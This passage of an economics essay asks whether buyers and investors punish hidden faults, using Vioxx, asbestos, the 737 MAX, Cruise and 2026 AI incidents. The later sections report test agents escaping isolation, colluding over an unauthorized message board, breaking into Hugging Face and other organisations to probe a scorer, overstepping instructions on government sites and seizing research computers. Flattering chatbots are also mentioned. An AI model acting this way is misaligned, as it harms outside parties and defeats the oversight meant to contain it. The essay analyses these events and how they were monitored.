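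The largest penalty was for what Meta told the public, not directly for how it ranked posts. According to *Meta ordered to pay $25bn to New Mexico* (2026), the New Mexico jury found 26 of 29 statements misleading and counted more than 43 million violations, based on how many people each statement was aimed at. A company could avoid a similar penalty by making fewer promises. The state's lawyer had asked for a sum large enough to affect Meta's share price, but the shares were trading 2% higher after the announcement, according to Boston 25 News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*. The rise is weak evidence that investors thought the penalty unimportant, because Meta was due to report its earnings that afternoon and investors may have expected the penalty to shrink on appeal.

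### What carries over to chatbots

Network effects carry over least from social media to chatbots. Someone who stops using a chatbot doesn't lose touch with friends who keep using it, and the surge of downloads for Claude in early 2026 showed how easily people can try a rival. A student may still feel obliged to use a chatbot because her classmates do, even if she would prefer that nobody did. No experiment like the one by Bursztyn and colleagues has established how common this is.

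Self-control problems could carry over to chatbots, along with the error of treating use as satisfaction. A recommender can only choose among existing posts, while a chatbot writes each answer for one person. Training on users' approval can shape every sentence of that answer, as the flattering version of GPT-4o showed. Chatbot conversations are also private. Milli and colleagues could study Twitter's algorithm by collecting public tweets, but an outsider studying a chatbot the same way would have to ask people for conversations they may not have shown anyone.

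A developer's incentive to keep people using a chatbot also depends on how it earns money. A subscriber who pays $20 a month brings in the same revenue whether he uses the chatbot for ten minutes or three hours a day, and longer conversations cost more to run. If he regrets the time he spends, he can cancel once, which is easier than resisting a feed every evening. An ad-supported chatbot is closer to Facebook, because each additional minute is a chance to show another ad.

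But subscriptions still reward companies for keeping people attached. Facebook's average US price in 2022 was $6.72 per thousand ad views, so showing a user ten more ads a day would earn about $2 a month. If flattery persuades a subscriber to stay for one more month, the company earns $20, as much as it would from nearly 3,000 ads at Facebook's price.

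## When buyers and investors reacted to asbestos, Vioxx, the 737 MAX and Cruise robotaxis

Few people now dispute that asbestos, the painkiller Vioxx and software in Boeing's 737 MAX killed people. Lawsuits and investigations have also revealed much of what the makers knew, so we can compare the date when someone could have known of the danger with the date when it began to cost the maker money. If the maker is publicly traded, economists can estimate part of that cost with an event study.

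### How an event study works

Share prices move every day for reasons that have nothing to do with the company. An event study subtracts the movement that the general market predicts and treats the rest as the effect of the news. In the version that MacKinlay (1997), in *Event Studies in Economics and Finance*, describes, the abnormal return on a given day is

AR = R − (α + βRₘ)

where *R* is the share's return that day and *Rₘ* is the market's. The numbers *α* and *β* describe how the share normally moves with the market, and the economist estimates them from an earlier period, such as the 120 trading days before the event. If the news may take several days to sink in, the economist adds up the abnormal returns for those days.

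Merck's shares fell from $45.07 to $33.00, or 26.8%, on September 30, 2004, when the company announced it was withdrawing Vioxx. The S&P 500 barely moved that day, so the broader market explains almost none of the fall. Rotthoff (2007), in *Product Liability Litigation*, estimated that Merck's return over the three days beginning with the announcement averaged 8.1 percentage points a day below what would be expected from the market's movement, or about 24 points in all. He found no significant effect in the days just after the announcement day, so investors seem to have absorbed the news at once. None of the 14 other drug companies he examined had share price moves significantly larger than expected from the market's movement.

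The method understates a loss when investors partly expected the news. If they had already seen a one-in-five chance that Merck would withdraw Vioxx, the share price would already have included a fifth of the loss. The $26.8 billion drop that day would then have been the other four-fifths of a full loss of $33.5 billion. Other news on the same day, such as a poor earnings report, can also distort the result, because the formula removes only the effect of the market's movement.

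The effect of news that emerges slowly is even harder to detect. In one of MacKinlay's calculations, a study of 50 companies had a 94% chance of detecting a 1% effect from daily returns but only a 12% chance from monthly ones. An event study may therefore miss the effect of a danger that becomes known gradually over ten years. With only one company and one event, the effect has to be large to stand out from ordinary daily price movements, as Merck's did.

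An event study also measures only what shareholders expect to lose, so it leaves out harm to anyone else unless shareholders expect the company to pay for it.

### Asbestos

Asbestos is a heat-resistant mineral fiber that builders and shipyards used as insulation for most of the twentieth century. Workers who breathe its dust can develop asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, or cancers such as mesothelioma, which usually appears 20 to 50 years after first exposure.

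The danger was knowable by 1930, when British government inspectors reported asbestosis in about a quarter of the asbestos textile workers they had examined. Johns-Manville, the largest American asbestos company, settled 11 suits by sick workers in 1933, on condition that their lawyer bring no more. In 1935 the president of another asbestos company wrote to Johns-Manville's lawyer that "the less said about asbestos, the better off we are," and the lawyer agreed. In 1949 Johns-Manville's own doctor advised against telling workers who did not yet feel ill that their X-rays showed signs of disease.

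Customers had little reason to punish the company. The shipyards and builders who paid for the insulation got a product that worked, and the people who died were mostly the workers who made or installed it. The delay also made the danger look cheap in purely financial terms. At an interest rate of 8%, a payment of $100,000 due in 40 years costs about $4,600 today, and in 1940 a manager could reasonably have doubted that a court would ever order it.

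Manufacturers began to bear the costs in the 1970s. Irving Selikoff, a New York doctor, had published studies in the 1960s that showed high death rates among insulation workers, and in 1973 a federal appeals court upheld an insulation worker's verdict against manufacturers that had not warned him. A few years later, lawyers found the incriminating letters from the 1930s. When Johns-Manville filed for bankruptcy on August 26, 1982, it faced about 16,500 suits and expected to owe at least $2 billion, nearly twice its net worth of about $1.1 billion. Investors had learned of the liability suit by suit, so no single day's drop in the share price would show what concealment had cost them.

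Johns-Manville was judgment-proof, meaning it could not pay its victims in full. A trust took over its debts to them in 1988 and ran short of money within two years. From 1995 the trust paid 10% of the value of each claim, and in 2001 it cut that to 5%. Across the industry, about 730,000 Americans had filed claims by 2002, and companies and their insurers had spent around $70 billion, more than half of which went to lawyers and other costs. This heavy penalty came about half a century after the letters. By then the managers who wrote them had retired or died, and many of the investors who lost money in 1982 had not owned shares when the company hid the danger.

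### Vioxx

Merck's delay lasted about four years. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved Vioxx, a painkiller, in May 1999. Merck ran a trial called VIGOR to find out whether the drug was easier on the stomach than older painkillers. The trial gave 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis either Vioxx or naproxen, one of the older drugs. Vioxx roughly halved the number of serious stomach and gut problems, as Merck had hoped. But 0.5% of the patients who took it had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of those on naproxen, according to *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*

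The FDA had these results by June 2000. They could mean that Vioxx caused heart attacks or that naproxen prevented them, as aspirin does. *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors* points out that the trial could not distinguish between these explanations because it had no placebo group. Merck preferred the naproxen explanation, which kept Vioxx on sale.

Ordinary use was unlikely to show whether Vioxx caused heart attacks. Many people with arthritis are old enough to be at risk of a heart attack anyway, so a doctor whose patient had one would rarely suspect a painkiller. Regulators rely mainly on doctors and patients to report suspected side effects. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib* (rofecoxib is the drug's chemical name) cites an estimate that more than 90% of serious side effects go unreported, and notes that these reporting systems are especially poor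 at detecting an increase in a common condition.

Investors had a public warning in September 2001, when the FDA published a letter accusing Merck of playing down the VIGOR findings in its advertising. *Top 20 Food and Drug Cases, 2009 & Cases to Watch, 2010* (2023) reports that Merck's shares fell 6.6% over the next few days but had recovered by October 1. The whole American market was also recovering from its fall after the September 11 attacks, so the rebound doesn't prove that investors had forgotten the letter. But they clearly did not expect the withdrawal in 2004. CBS News' *Why Merck Will Win Its Vioxx Supreme Court Case* quotes a court ruling that said securities analysts were surprised by how suddenly it happened.

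Merck ran a trial to test whether Vioxx prevented growths in the bowel. Among the 2,600 patients, those on Vioxx had more heart attacks and strokes than those on a placebo, and the difference appeared after 18 months. In KFF Health News' *Merck Withdraws Arthritis Drug Vioxx From Market Over Safety Concerns*, Merck's chief executive said the company could have kept selling the drug with a stronger warning, but it chose to withdraw it.

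Merck's shares kept reacting to news about what it had known and what it might owe. Rotthoff recorded these one-day changes, which are raw movements without any correction for the market:

| Date | News | Change in Merck's shares | Change in market value |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 30, 2004 | Merck withdraws Vioxx | −26.8% | −$26.8 billion |
| November 1, 2004 | The Wall Street Journal reports that executives had worried about heart risks in the 1990s | −9.7% | −$6.7 billion |
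| August 19, 2005 | Merck loses the first trial | −7.7% | −$5.1 billion |
| November 3, 2005 | Merck wins a trial | +3.8% | +$2.3 billion |

The November 2004 fall is the best evidence that investors priced concealment separately from the drug's danger. Investors already knew that Vioxx was dangerous and off the market, so the report mainly changed Merck's chances in court. Later documents supported the suspicion of concealment. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* describes a published Merck trial that left out the deaths of some participants. The trial's lead author said Merck had designed and run the trial, written the first draft, and given him the data on heart problems.

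The September fall is harder to interpret as punishment for selling a dangerous drug. Vioxx brought in $2.5 billion a year and had about nine years of patent protection left, so much of the loss was future profit that Merck gave up by withdrawing it. If Merck kept half of those sales as profit, nine years of that profit would have been worth about $7.8 billion, discounted at 8% a year. Merck would have kept most of that money by staying quiet. A company in that position has to weigh a certain loss now against a larger but uncertain one later, and more people are injured while it waits.

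In 2007 Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the injury suits, far less than some analysts had feared, and by then its shares were worth more than before the withdrawal. It later paid $950 million to settle government charges and $830 million to shareholders. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* cites an estimate of up to 120,000 heart attacks and similar events in the United States, of which 40,000 to 60,000 were fatal. At $5 million per life, even 40,000 deaths come to $200 billion, about 30 times what Merck paid in the three settlements and more than seven times what its shareholders lost in September 2004. The death toll is an extrapolation, and Vioxx also spared some patients dangerous stomach bleeding, but Merck's payments would match the harm only if the estimate were far too high.

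### The 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX had a program called MCAS that pushed the plane's nose down when a single sensor indicated that it was too high. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. *When Accountants Design Aircraft* (Advisor Perspectives, 2022) describes how the crew of a Lion Air flight from Bali to Jakarta struggled to control the plane's pitch on October 28, 2018, until an off-duty pilot in the cockpit helped them. The next morning, the same plane crashed into the Java Sea with a different crew, killing 189 people. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after a similar failure, killing another 157.

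| | After the Lion Air crash | After the Ethiopian Airlines crash |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's shares | Down 6.6% on the first day, then up to a record high by March 1 | Down about 11%, or $27 billion, in two trading days |
| Airlines | Kept flying the MAX and taking new ones; Lion Air threatened to cancel orders | Several stopped flying it within two days; Garuda Indonesia asked to cancel 49 |
| Regulators | Told pilots how to respond to the failure | Grounded the MAX almost everywhere within days |

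The first-day fall in October probably overstates investors' concern about the Lion Air crash, because they were also reacting to reports of new American tariffs on Chinese goods, and China was one of Boeing's largest markets. By March 1 investors had decided that the crash hardly mattered to Boeing's future. The shares were about 23% above their price before the crash, while the S&P 500 had gained about 5%.

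That judgment was understandable given what they knew. Bad maintenance or pilot error could have caused a single crash, and Boeing encouraged people to look at both. But in December 2018 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, estimated that without a fix the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It let the planes keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software, and the public did not see the estimate for another year. Boeing also withheld information from the FAA. In 2021 the company admitted that two of its senior pilots had misled the agency about MCAS before the plane went into service.

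After a second 737 MAX crash made coincidence an unlikely explanation, the reaction was very fast. Yet airlines did not abandon Boeing. In June 2019, with the MAX still grounded, the owner of British Airways signed a letter of intent to buy 200 of them. Airbus, the only other large maker of such planes, had sold out its production for years ahead, so airlines unhappy with Boeing had almost no alternative.

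Boeing lost more money over the 737 MAX crashes than the usual monetary value of the lives lost. It put its costs from the grounding at more than $20 billion, and in 2021 it agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge, including compensation for airlines and families. At $10 million a life, the 346 deaths come to about $3.5 billion. But most of Boeing's costs came from regulators grounding the planes. Had they let the MAX fly until the new software was ready, Boeing would have lost much less money, even though the planes might have done much more harm.

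### Crashes blamed on airlines

Market discipline should work well on airlines that crash planes, because crashes are easy to see and trace, and passengers can often book the same route with a rival. Mitchell and Maloney (1989), in *Crisis in the Cockpit?*, compared crashes that were the airline's fault with crashes that were not. Airlines at fault lost value and the others showed no clear reaction, so investors were not just responding to the horror of a crash. Mitchell and Maloney attributed part of the loss to higher insurance premiums and the rest to damaged reputation.

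Krieger and Chen (2015), in *Post-accident stock returns of aircraft manufacturers based on potential fault*, found that a manufacturer's shares quickly lose nearly 0.5% after a typical accident, but that the reaction differs strikingly with the manufacturer's potential fault. Half a percent of Boeing's value in October 2018 was about $1 billion, which is a small average loss for a company of that size but a large one for a single accident it may not have caused.

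Scheraga and Ornstein, in *Market forces and airline safety*, also found large movements in share prices after accidents, but concluded that these reflect the use of airline shares as short-term investments and give airlines no direct motive to improve safety. Their objection is strong when a share price recovers within days, since managers can wait, but weaker for higher insurance premiums and empty seats, which cost the airline money whatever its shares do. Airlines also work under strict safety rules, so their good record is not evidence that markets alone would have produced it.

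### Cruise and Waymo

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, lost its main market within weeks of one accident. On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which hit her and stopped. The car's software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

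Many companies could have survived this, since another driver caused the original collision. Cruise made it much worse in its meetings with officials the next day. More than 100 employees already knew about the dragging, but those at the meetings did not point it out. They tried to play the full video and left officials to notice the dragging themselves, but a poor internet connection interrupted some showings. On October 24 California suspended Cruise's permits to carry passengers without a driver, partly because the state believed the company had misrepresented the accident. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide two days later and recalled the software in all 950 of its cars. Its chief executive resigned in November.

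An event study of General Motors' shares would have trouble isolating the effect of Cruise's suspension, because on the same day the company reported quarterly earnings and its workers were on strike. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis, after spending more than $10 billion on the business. It cited growing competition and the cost of expanding, so the accident was not the only reason. Even so, Cruise's losses were many times the harm to the one woman it had injured, who reportedly received a settlement of at least $8 million. The comparison should also include any injuries the same fault would have caused as the fleet grew, but nobody knows how large that harm would have been.

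Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, kept its permits and took over much of the market that Cruise had hoped to win. It was giving about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and 400,000 by February 2026, when investors valued it at $126 billion. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that safety helped decide which self-driving companies succeeded. But California suspended Cruise's permits, so passengers never had the chance to show whether they would have left on their own.

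Waymo's later record suggests that many would have stayed. In late 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo's cars had repeatedly driven past school buses stopped for children. Waymo updated its software in November, but the district's cameras recorded more violations afterward, and in December the company recalled the software in about 3,000 cars. In January 2026 one of its cars hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries, and federal regulators opened an investigation. Ridership kept growing throughout. The school bus violations endangered children outside the cars rather than passengers, and the district detected them with cameras on its buses, not through rider complaints.

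Waymo's passengers may also have judged correctly that its cars are safer than human drivers. Waymo estimates from 127 million driverless miles through September 2025 that its cars had about 90% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had on the same roads. Deaths are too rare for a similar comparison. American drivers average about 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles, so we would expect fewer than two in 127 million miles.

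### The faults missing from these histories

Asbestos, Vioxx and the 737 MAX are famous because they killed people. If a company finds a hidden fault and fixes it before anyone dies, historians rarely hear of it. If companies quietly fixed 95 of every 100 hidden faults and the other five became disasters, a history of disasters would leave out the 95 successes.

One such repair became public only by chance. In 1978 the structural engineer William LeMessurier realized that a strong wind from the wrong direction could topple the occupied Citicorp tower in New York. Welders reinforced its joints at night for weeks, and the public did not learn why until 1995. LeMessurier and the building's owner stood to lose a lot if it collapsed, but he also described a sense of professional duty. Even a complete list of quiet repairs would not show how many market pressure had caused.

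Drug withdrawals are a less selective sample because they include faults that never became scandals. *The Financial and Market Impact of Catastrophic Product Failure* (Zhang, 2006) cites the FDA's figure of 14 prescription drugs withdrawn since 1996. About 4% of new drugs eventually leave the market because of serious side effects that earlier trials missed, according to *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib*. But lists of withdrawals omit drugs that companies abandon during testing, and abandoning a drug at that stage may be the most common way for a company to remove a hidden danger.

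Histories of disasters also leave out harms that nobody traced to a product. Merck learned of Vioxx's heart attack risk from a trial that happened to include a placebo group and last long enough to reveal it. Without that trial, doctors might have kept attributing the extra heart attacks to old age.

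## AI agents that broke into outside systems in 2026, and how customers responded

Vioxx and the 737 MAX killed people before their makers lost much money over the danger. In July 2026 a hidden fault in AI systems came to light after doing far less harm, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers. OpenAI's products kept working, and OpenAI said the attack had not affected its customers' data. The episode therefore tests whether customers punish a serious fault that has become public but has not yet hurt them.

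### The attack on Hugging Face

In early July, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to isolate from one another and from the internet. Some got around those limits and, between July 11 and 13, broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data. They obtained a limited amount of private data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal research model carried out most of the intrusion, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available, played a smaller part.

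Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had received impossible tasks. They soon worked out how to produce the right answers without doing the work, but they believed the scoring program would also check their methods. METR concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers, the motive OpenAI (2026) had first reported in July.

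The scorer did not make the check the agents expected, so the attack gained them nothing. This was the same kind of cheating that annoys customers of coding agents, but these agents continued for days and attacked a company that had no part in the test. Some recognized that they were going beyond their task and joined in anyway, while others refused.

METR's conclusion covers only the attack. The investigation left out earlier incidents during training, and METR did not check OpenAI's account or planned fixes.

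OpenAI's commercial products run with standing instructions and monitoring that were missing from the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. When OpenAI repeated the test, it found that ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could reduce the models' tendency to break into computer systems more than a hundredfold. The company had switched off some safeguards to measure how dangerous the models could be, but it could have monitored them more closely without affecting that measurement. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitors using what it learned from this attack.

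A company that responds mainly to customers would likewise put its strongest safeguards where customers would notice a failure.

### How long the public waited

Hugging Face detected the intruders and announced the break-in on July 16. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on July 20 and disclosed this the next day. But in late May, one of OpenAI's teams had seen an agent using an unauthorized message board and reaching the internet. When heavy agent activity caused an outage in early July, the managers who dealt with it didn't know what that team had seen, or didn't understand its importance. They repaired the system and restarted the tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described several such signs that the company had missed or failed to act on.

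Other developers soon disclosed incidents too. On July 30, Anthropic announced that its models had broken into three organizations during tests dating back to April. *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations after rogue AI agent incidents* (Nairametrics, 2026) reports that Meta disclosed a similar case in August. *AI Agents Broke Boundaries, Costing OpenAI $500K Daily* (Cross, 2026) reports that a Google Gemini model also reached outside companies' systems.

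| Developer | Event | Disclosure | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Agents reach the internet and message each other, seen in late May | August 5, at a security conference | About ten weeks |
| OpenAI | Attack on Hugging Face, July 11–13 | July 16 by Hugging Face, July 21 by OpenAI | 5 and 10 days from the start |
| OpenAI | Agents exceed instructions on US government websites, summer | September 25 | Weeks or months |
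| Anthropic | Break-ins at three organizations, the earliest in April | July 30 | Three to four months for the earliest |
| Meta | Break-in at one organization, date not announced | August | Unknown |
| Google | Access to outside companies' systems, date not announced | By early October | Unknown |

The shortest delay in disclosure came when the victim, Hugging Face, announced the attack first. OpenAI could hardly have kept its part secret for long after that, so its quick admission is weak evidence of how it would have handled a break-in that nobody else had noticed.

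Meta blamed a misconfiguration that gave its model internet access. That explains how the model got out, but not why it then broke into someone else's system. A developer that treats the whole problem as a wrong setting may correct the setting without changing the model's behavior.

Buyers could have known something about the danger before July. METR had recently documented dozens of incidents in which agents at the major AI companies misbehaved, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. But customers could not have learned the full number, because the developers did not yet know it themselves. On October 1, OpenAI said it had notified more than 100 organizations of unauthorized activity by its agents, according to Reuters' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 organisations over rogue AI agent activity* (2026). It was still searching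 50 petabytes of records, which it expected to take months. The attack on Hugging Face was the worst case it had found so far.

### The pauses and the shelved model

OpenAI responded with measures that slowed its own work.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| July 21 | Announced strict controls on its research systems | To contain security flaws while it fixed them |
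| Announced August 18 | Paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release | To strengthen and test the security of its research systems |
| Until August 28 | Held back its largest planned training run | To check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment |
| September 25 | Paused training of its latest models | To put additional safeguards in place |
| Reported September 28 | Shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests |

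OpenAI paused training in September, hours after disclosing the incidents involving government websites, as Condon (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. In one case, agents gathering public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission reposted it elsewhere without being asked. The more worrying event had occurred the previous weekend, when an agent again escaped from its test environment. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, pointed out that the security upgrades made after July were insufficient.

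OpenAI is improving isolation and monitoring, which make an escape harder whatever the agent is trying to do. It is also training its models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from unknown agents. So far, it is easier to get evidence that isolation and monitoring work than evidence that the training does. Even a large improvement may leave a problem at this scale. If 1% of 30,000 agents would attack an outside system, a hundredfold reduction would still leave three that would, and in July a single agent started the message board that 1,200 agents eventually used.

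OpenAI kept selling new products despite the pauses. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra on September 3, eight days after publishing its report on the attack. A cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Terra, followed in October, and GPT-6.2 was on sale by early December.

### Partners, employees and governments

As the victim of the attack, Hugging Face had the most reason to be angry, but it put no visible commercial pressure on OpenAI. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, publicly thanked OpenAI for its collaboration. OpenAI gave Hugging Face's security team access to models that it restricts to trusted users, and Hugging Face may have valued that help more than a public quarrel. It had also long argued that AI safety requires openness, and the attack gave it a chance to repeat that argument.

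IANS, which advises corporate security teams, gave companies that buy AI a more critical reading of OpenAI's postmortem. *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) found significant gaps in OpenAI's monitoring and governance. IANS's experts also thought the postmortem left open which standards and controls the industry should adopt. Until buyers agree on such standards, they can't easily write them into contracts.

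Engineers and chief executives at AI companies publicly warned about the technology they were building, and some said it could destroy humanity. An employee who gives such a warning can damage the company's reputation, and one who resigns is expensive to replace. But a warning about the whole industry gives customers little reason to choose one supplier over another.

American lawmakers pressed the companies to slow down. President Trump, who thought fears of AI were overblown, said the United States would not be "putting on brakes." In late September he announced a voluntary safety agreement with leading AI companies. He had also agreed with China's president to share information about AI dangers. The political risk to developers grew in November, when Democrats won control of Congress and began planning a series of AI bills.

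### What OpenAI's revenue shows

In mid-August, press reports put OpenAI's annualized revenue, its current pace of sales projected over a whole year, at more than $40 billion. In late September, Axios, citing unnamed sources, put it near $70 billion. On those figures, OpenAI's pace of sales rose by about 70% in six weeks, just after the public learned of the attack.

Later reports erased most of that increase. In October, Reuters reported that the figure for September was $50 billion, and OpenAI's finance chief later confirmed that this was close. Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026) attributes the $20 billion difference to counting everything that customers paid through OpenAI's partners. The company's quarterly revenue also fits the lower figure. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reported $10 billion for July through September. That averages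 $40 billion a year, as would be expected if the annual rate was $40 billion in the middle of the quarter and $50 billion at the end.

Even on the lower figures, OpenAI's quarterly revenue was nearly 50% higher than in the spring, and the number of paying ChatGPT customers rose to about 100 million, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). New customers therefore outnumbered any who left because of the attack.

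But these totals do not show that customers were indifferent. OpenAI launched a popular model during the same weeks, cut its prices and promoted agents that automate office work. Without the attack, those changes might have added $10 billion to its annualized revenue, in which case the attack cost it nothing, or $15 billion, in which case the attack cost it $5 billion. The reported figure would be $50 billion in both cases.

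To isolate the break-ins' effect on OpenAI's growth, one would have to compare OpenAI with a similar company that had none. Anthropic, the most obvious candidate, doesn't qualify because it had disclosed break-ins too. Its revenue grew 47% in the same quarter, almost as fast as OpenAI's. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz attributed Anthropic's slower growth that quarter mainly to models that users disliked and to the terms on which it kept customers' data.

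Customers who wanted to leave OpenAI over the attack would also have had trouble finding a clearly safer supplier, since its main rivals were making similar disclosures. OpenAI's revenue figure, which combines active subscriptions with a projection based on recent use, is slow to reflect some decisions to leave. If a company signed a one-year subscription in June and decided in July not to renew it, its payments would still count until the following summer.

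### The slowdown in the autumn

OpenAI's sales then stopped growing. Its annualized revenue was still about $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20% below its internal forecast for the quarter, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Hindustan Times reprinted as *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). The Journal's sources blamed the weak reception of GPT-6.2. Reuters said in *OpenAI trails internal fourth-quarter revenue targets, WSJ reports* that it could not immediately verify the account.

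The Journal's evidence on what businesses bought fits the explanation about GPT-6.2 better than a delayed reaction to the break-ins, though the timing suits both. The news about government websites and the 100 organizations came out just before sales stalled. On OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many developers' models, OpenAI's share of business spending, measured against Anthropic's, rose from about 20% in January to nearly 60% after GPT-6 came out, then fell to the mid-30s. Customers moved to OpenAI in large numbers less than three months after the attack became public and moved back when its next model disappointed them. Some may have preferred Anthropic's reputation for caution, but they had still left Anthropic in September.

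OpenRouter's customers can change models easily and may not be typical of large companies with annual contracts. Still, their behavior shows how fast buyers can punish a fault they care about. OpenAI apparently lost sales within weeks because a model did less well than expected.

### Investors and the collapse of trust

OpenAI has no publicly traded shares, so an event study cannot directly measure how its investors reacted in July. At the end of October, OpenAI lowered the valuation in its latest funding round from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion and cut the amount it hoped to raise by $10 billion. It had also postponed its stock market listing until 2027. Investors told the Journal they were worried about the company's finances, and OpenAI had promised to spend about $750 billion on computing by the end of the decade.

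Investors reacted more clearly to slow sales. Shares in SoftBank, an OpenAI investor, fell 7.1% the day after the Journal reported in December that OpenAI's revenue had stalled, according to UA.News' *Выручка OpenAI почти на 20% ниже прогноза*. SoftBank owns many other businesses, so the fall is only a rough measure of what investors thought of OpenAI.

When Anthropic sold shares to the public, 93 of the 335 pages in its October filing described risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity." CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic warned its models might gain access to other companies' systems against a user's intent. Investors still bought $81 billion of shares, the largest public offering ever. The shares fell below the offering price at one point but were 45% above it by December 3. Companies commonly list every danger they can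 think of in such filings, so investors may have discounted the warnings.

*AI's four colliding crises* (Pandey, 2026), published by Axios on November 14, described a collapse of trust in the AI industry. The break-ins were part of only one of the four crises, and the others were political opposition, doubts about AI companies' finances and scandals involving their leaders. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for AI, had lost nearly a quarter of its market value in about two weeks, but Pandey linked the fall to the scandal that ended with its chief executive's departure. Voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, but they may have objected to noise or electricity use rather than to the break-ins. Anthropic's expected valuation was about $600 billion lower than investors had imagined a few months earlier, but technology shares in general were also falling.

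In YouGov polls taken after the attack, three in five Britons said they were not fans of the big AI companies (Hale, 2026, *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*). But Americans already distrusted AI before the attack, even as they used it more. In a Quinnipiac University poll from the spring, 51% said they used AI for research, up from 37% a year earlier, according to The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*. Only 21% trusted its answers most of the time, about the same as before, and the share who thought AI did more harm than good in daily life had risen from 44% to 55%. To measure the effect of the break-ins, a pollster would have to ask the same people the same questions before and after July, and even then a fall in trust would not necessarily mean a fall in sales.

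### Why the developers acted

OpenAI tightened its controls within about a day of learning that its agents were responsible, before customers had time to leave. It then delayed its research while revenue was rising. Both actions support the view that developers acted before customers forced them to.

However, the threat of losing customers can influence a company's behavior even if none leave, as in Klein and Leffler's model. OpenAI was trying to sell to large companies and preparing for a stock market listing, so it had good reason to worry about its reputation even while sales were growing.

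Anthropic openly warned of a similar risk in its filing, saying that a serious incident at any leading developer could damage the whole industry's reputation and lead to public backlash and sweeping regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. That risk gives each developer a reason to be careful, but a weaker one than if it bore all the damage from its own failures instead of sharing it with rivals. It also gives developers a reason to want rules that bind everyone.

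Governments may have been a greater threat to AI companies than customers were. IPS Journal's *Tech's own goal* recalls that Germany shut down all its nuclear power plants after the Fukushima disaster in Japan because the public had turned against them. Nuclear companies lost that business through a political decision, without their customers having to switch. An AI company whose agents have just overstepped their instructions on federal websites could reasonably fear a similar decision, even under a president who opposes restrictions.

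OpenAI also had its own reason to stop such attacks, regardless of outside pressure. From July 13 to 19, its agents attacked the company's own network and gained full control of a group of research computers.

OpenAI's conduct before the attack is some evidence about which motive mattered most. In late May some of its staff knew that agents were escaping their limits, but the public did not. The company repaired the July outage and resumed testing. After the attack became public, it paused training twice. Outside attention is one explanation for the difference. Another is that the attack was far more serious than anything before it, and that the managers who could have stopped the tests in early July had not understood the earlier signs. Records of who knew what in May and June would help separate these explanations, but METR's investigation did not cover that period.

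Anthropic's plans suggest that developers don't expect customers to reward caution by itself. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the industry to slow down. Anthropic committed to accepting embedded outside evaluators, but Mowshowitz interprets its filing to mean that it won't slow down unless its rivals do. Anthropic would have less reason to wait for them if it expected careful development to win enough customers to cover the cost of going slower.

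## Rivals, journalists, evaluators and insurers as enforcers

Customers who cannot detect a hidden fault can still act on it if someone else reports it. An outsider has to get access to the system or to records about it, detect the fault and publish the finding. Customers then have to notice the finding and choose differently because of it, and the developer has to correct the fault in response. If each of these six steps had an independent 80% chance of success, the whole chain would succeed about a quarter of the time.

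A developer may also correct a fault as soon as it learns that someone plans to publish the finding, before any buyer has heard of it.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

Rival developers have the skill to test a model, and they can usually buy access to it like any other customer. In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own alignment tests on each other's public models. Both published their results on August 27.

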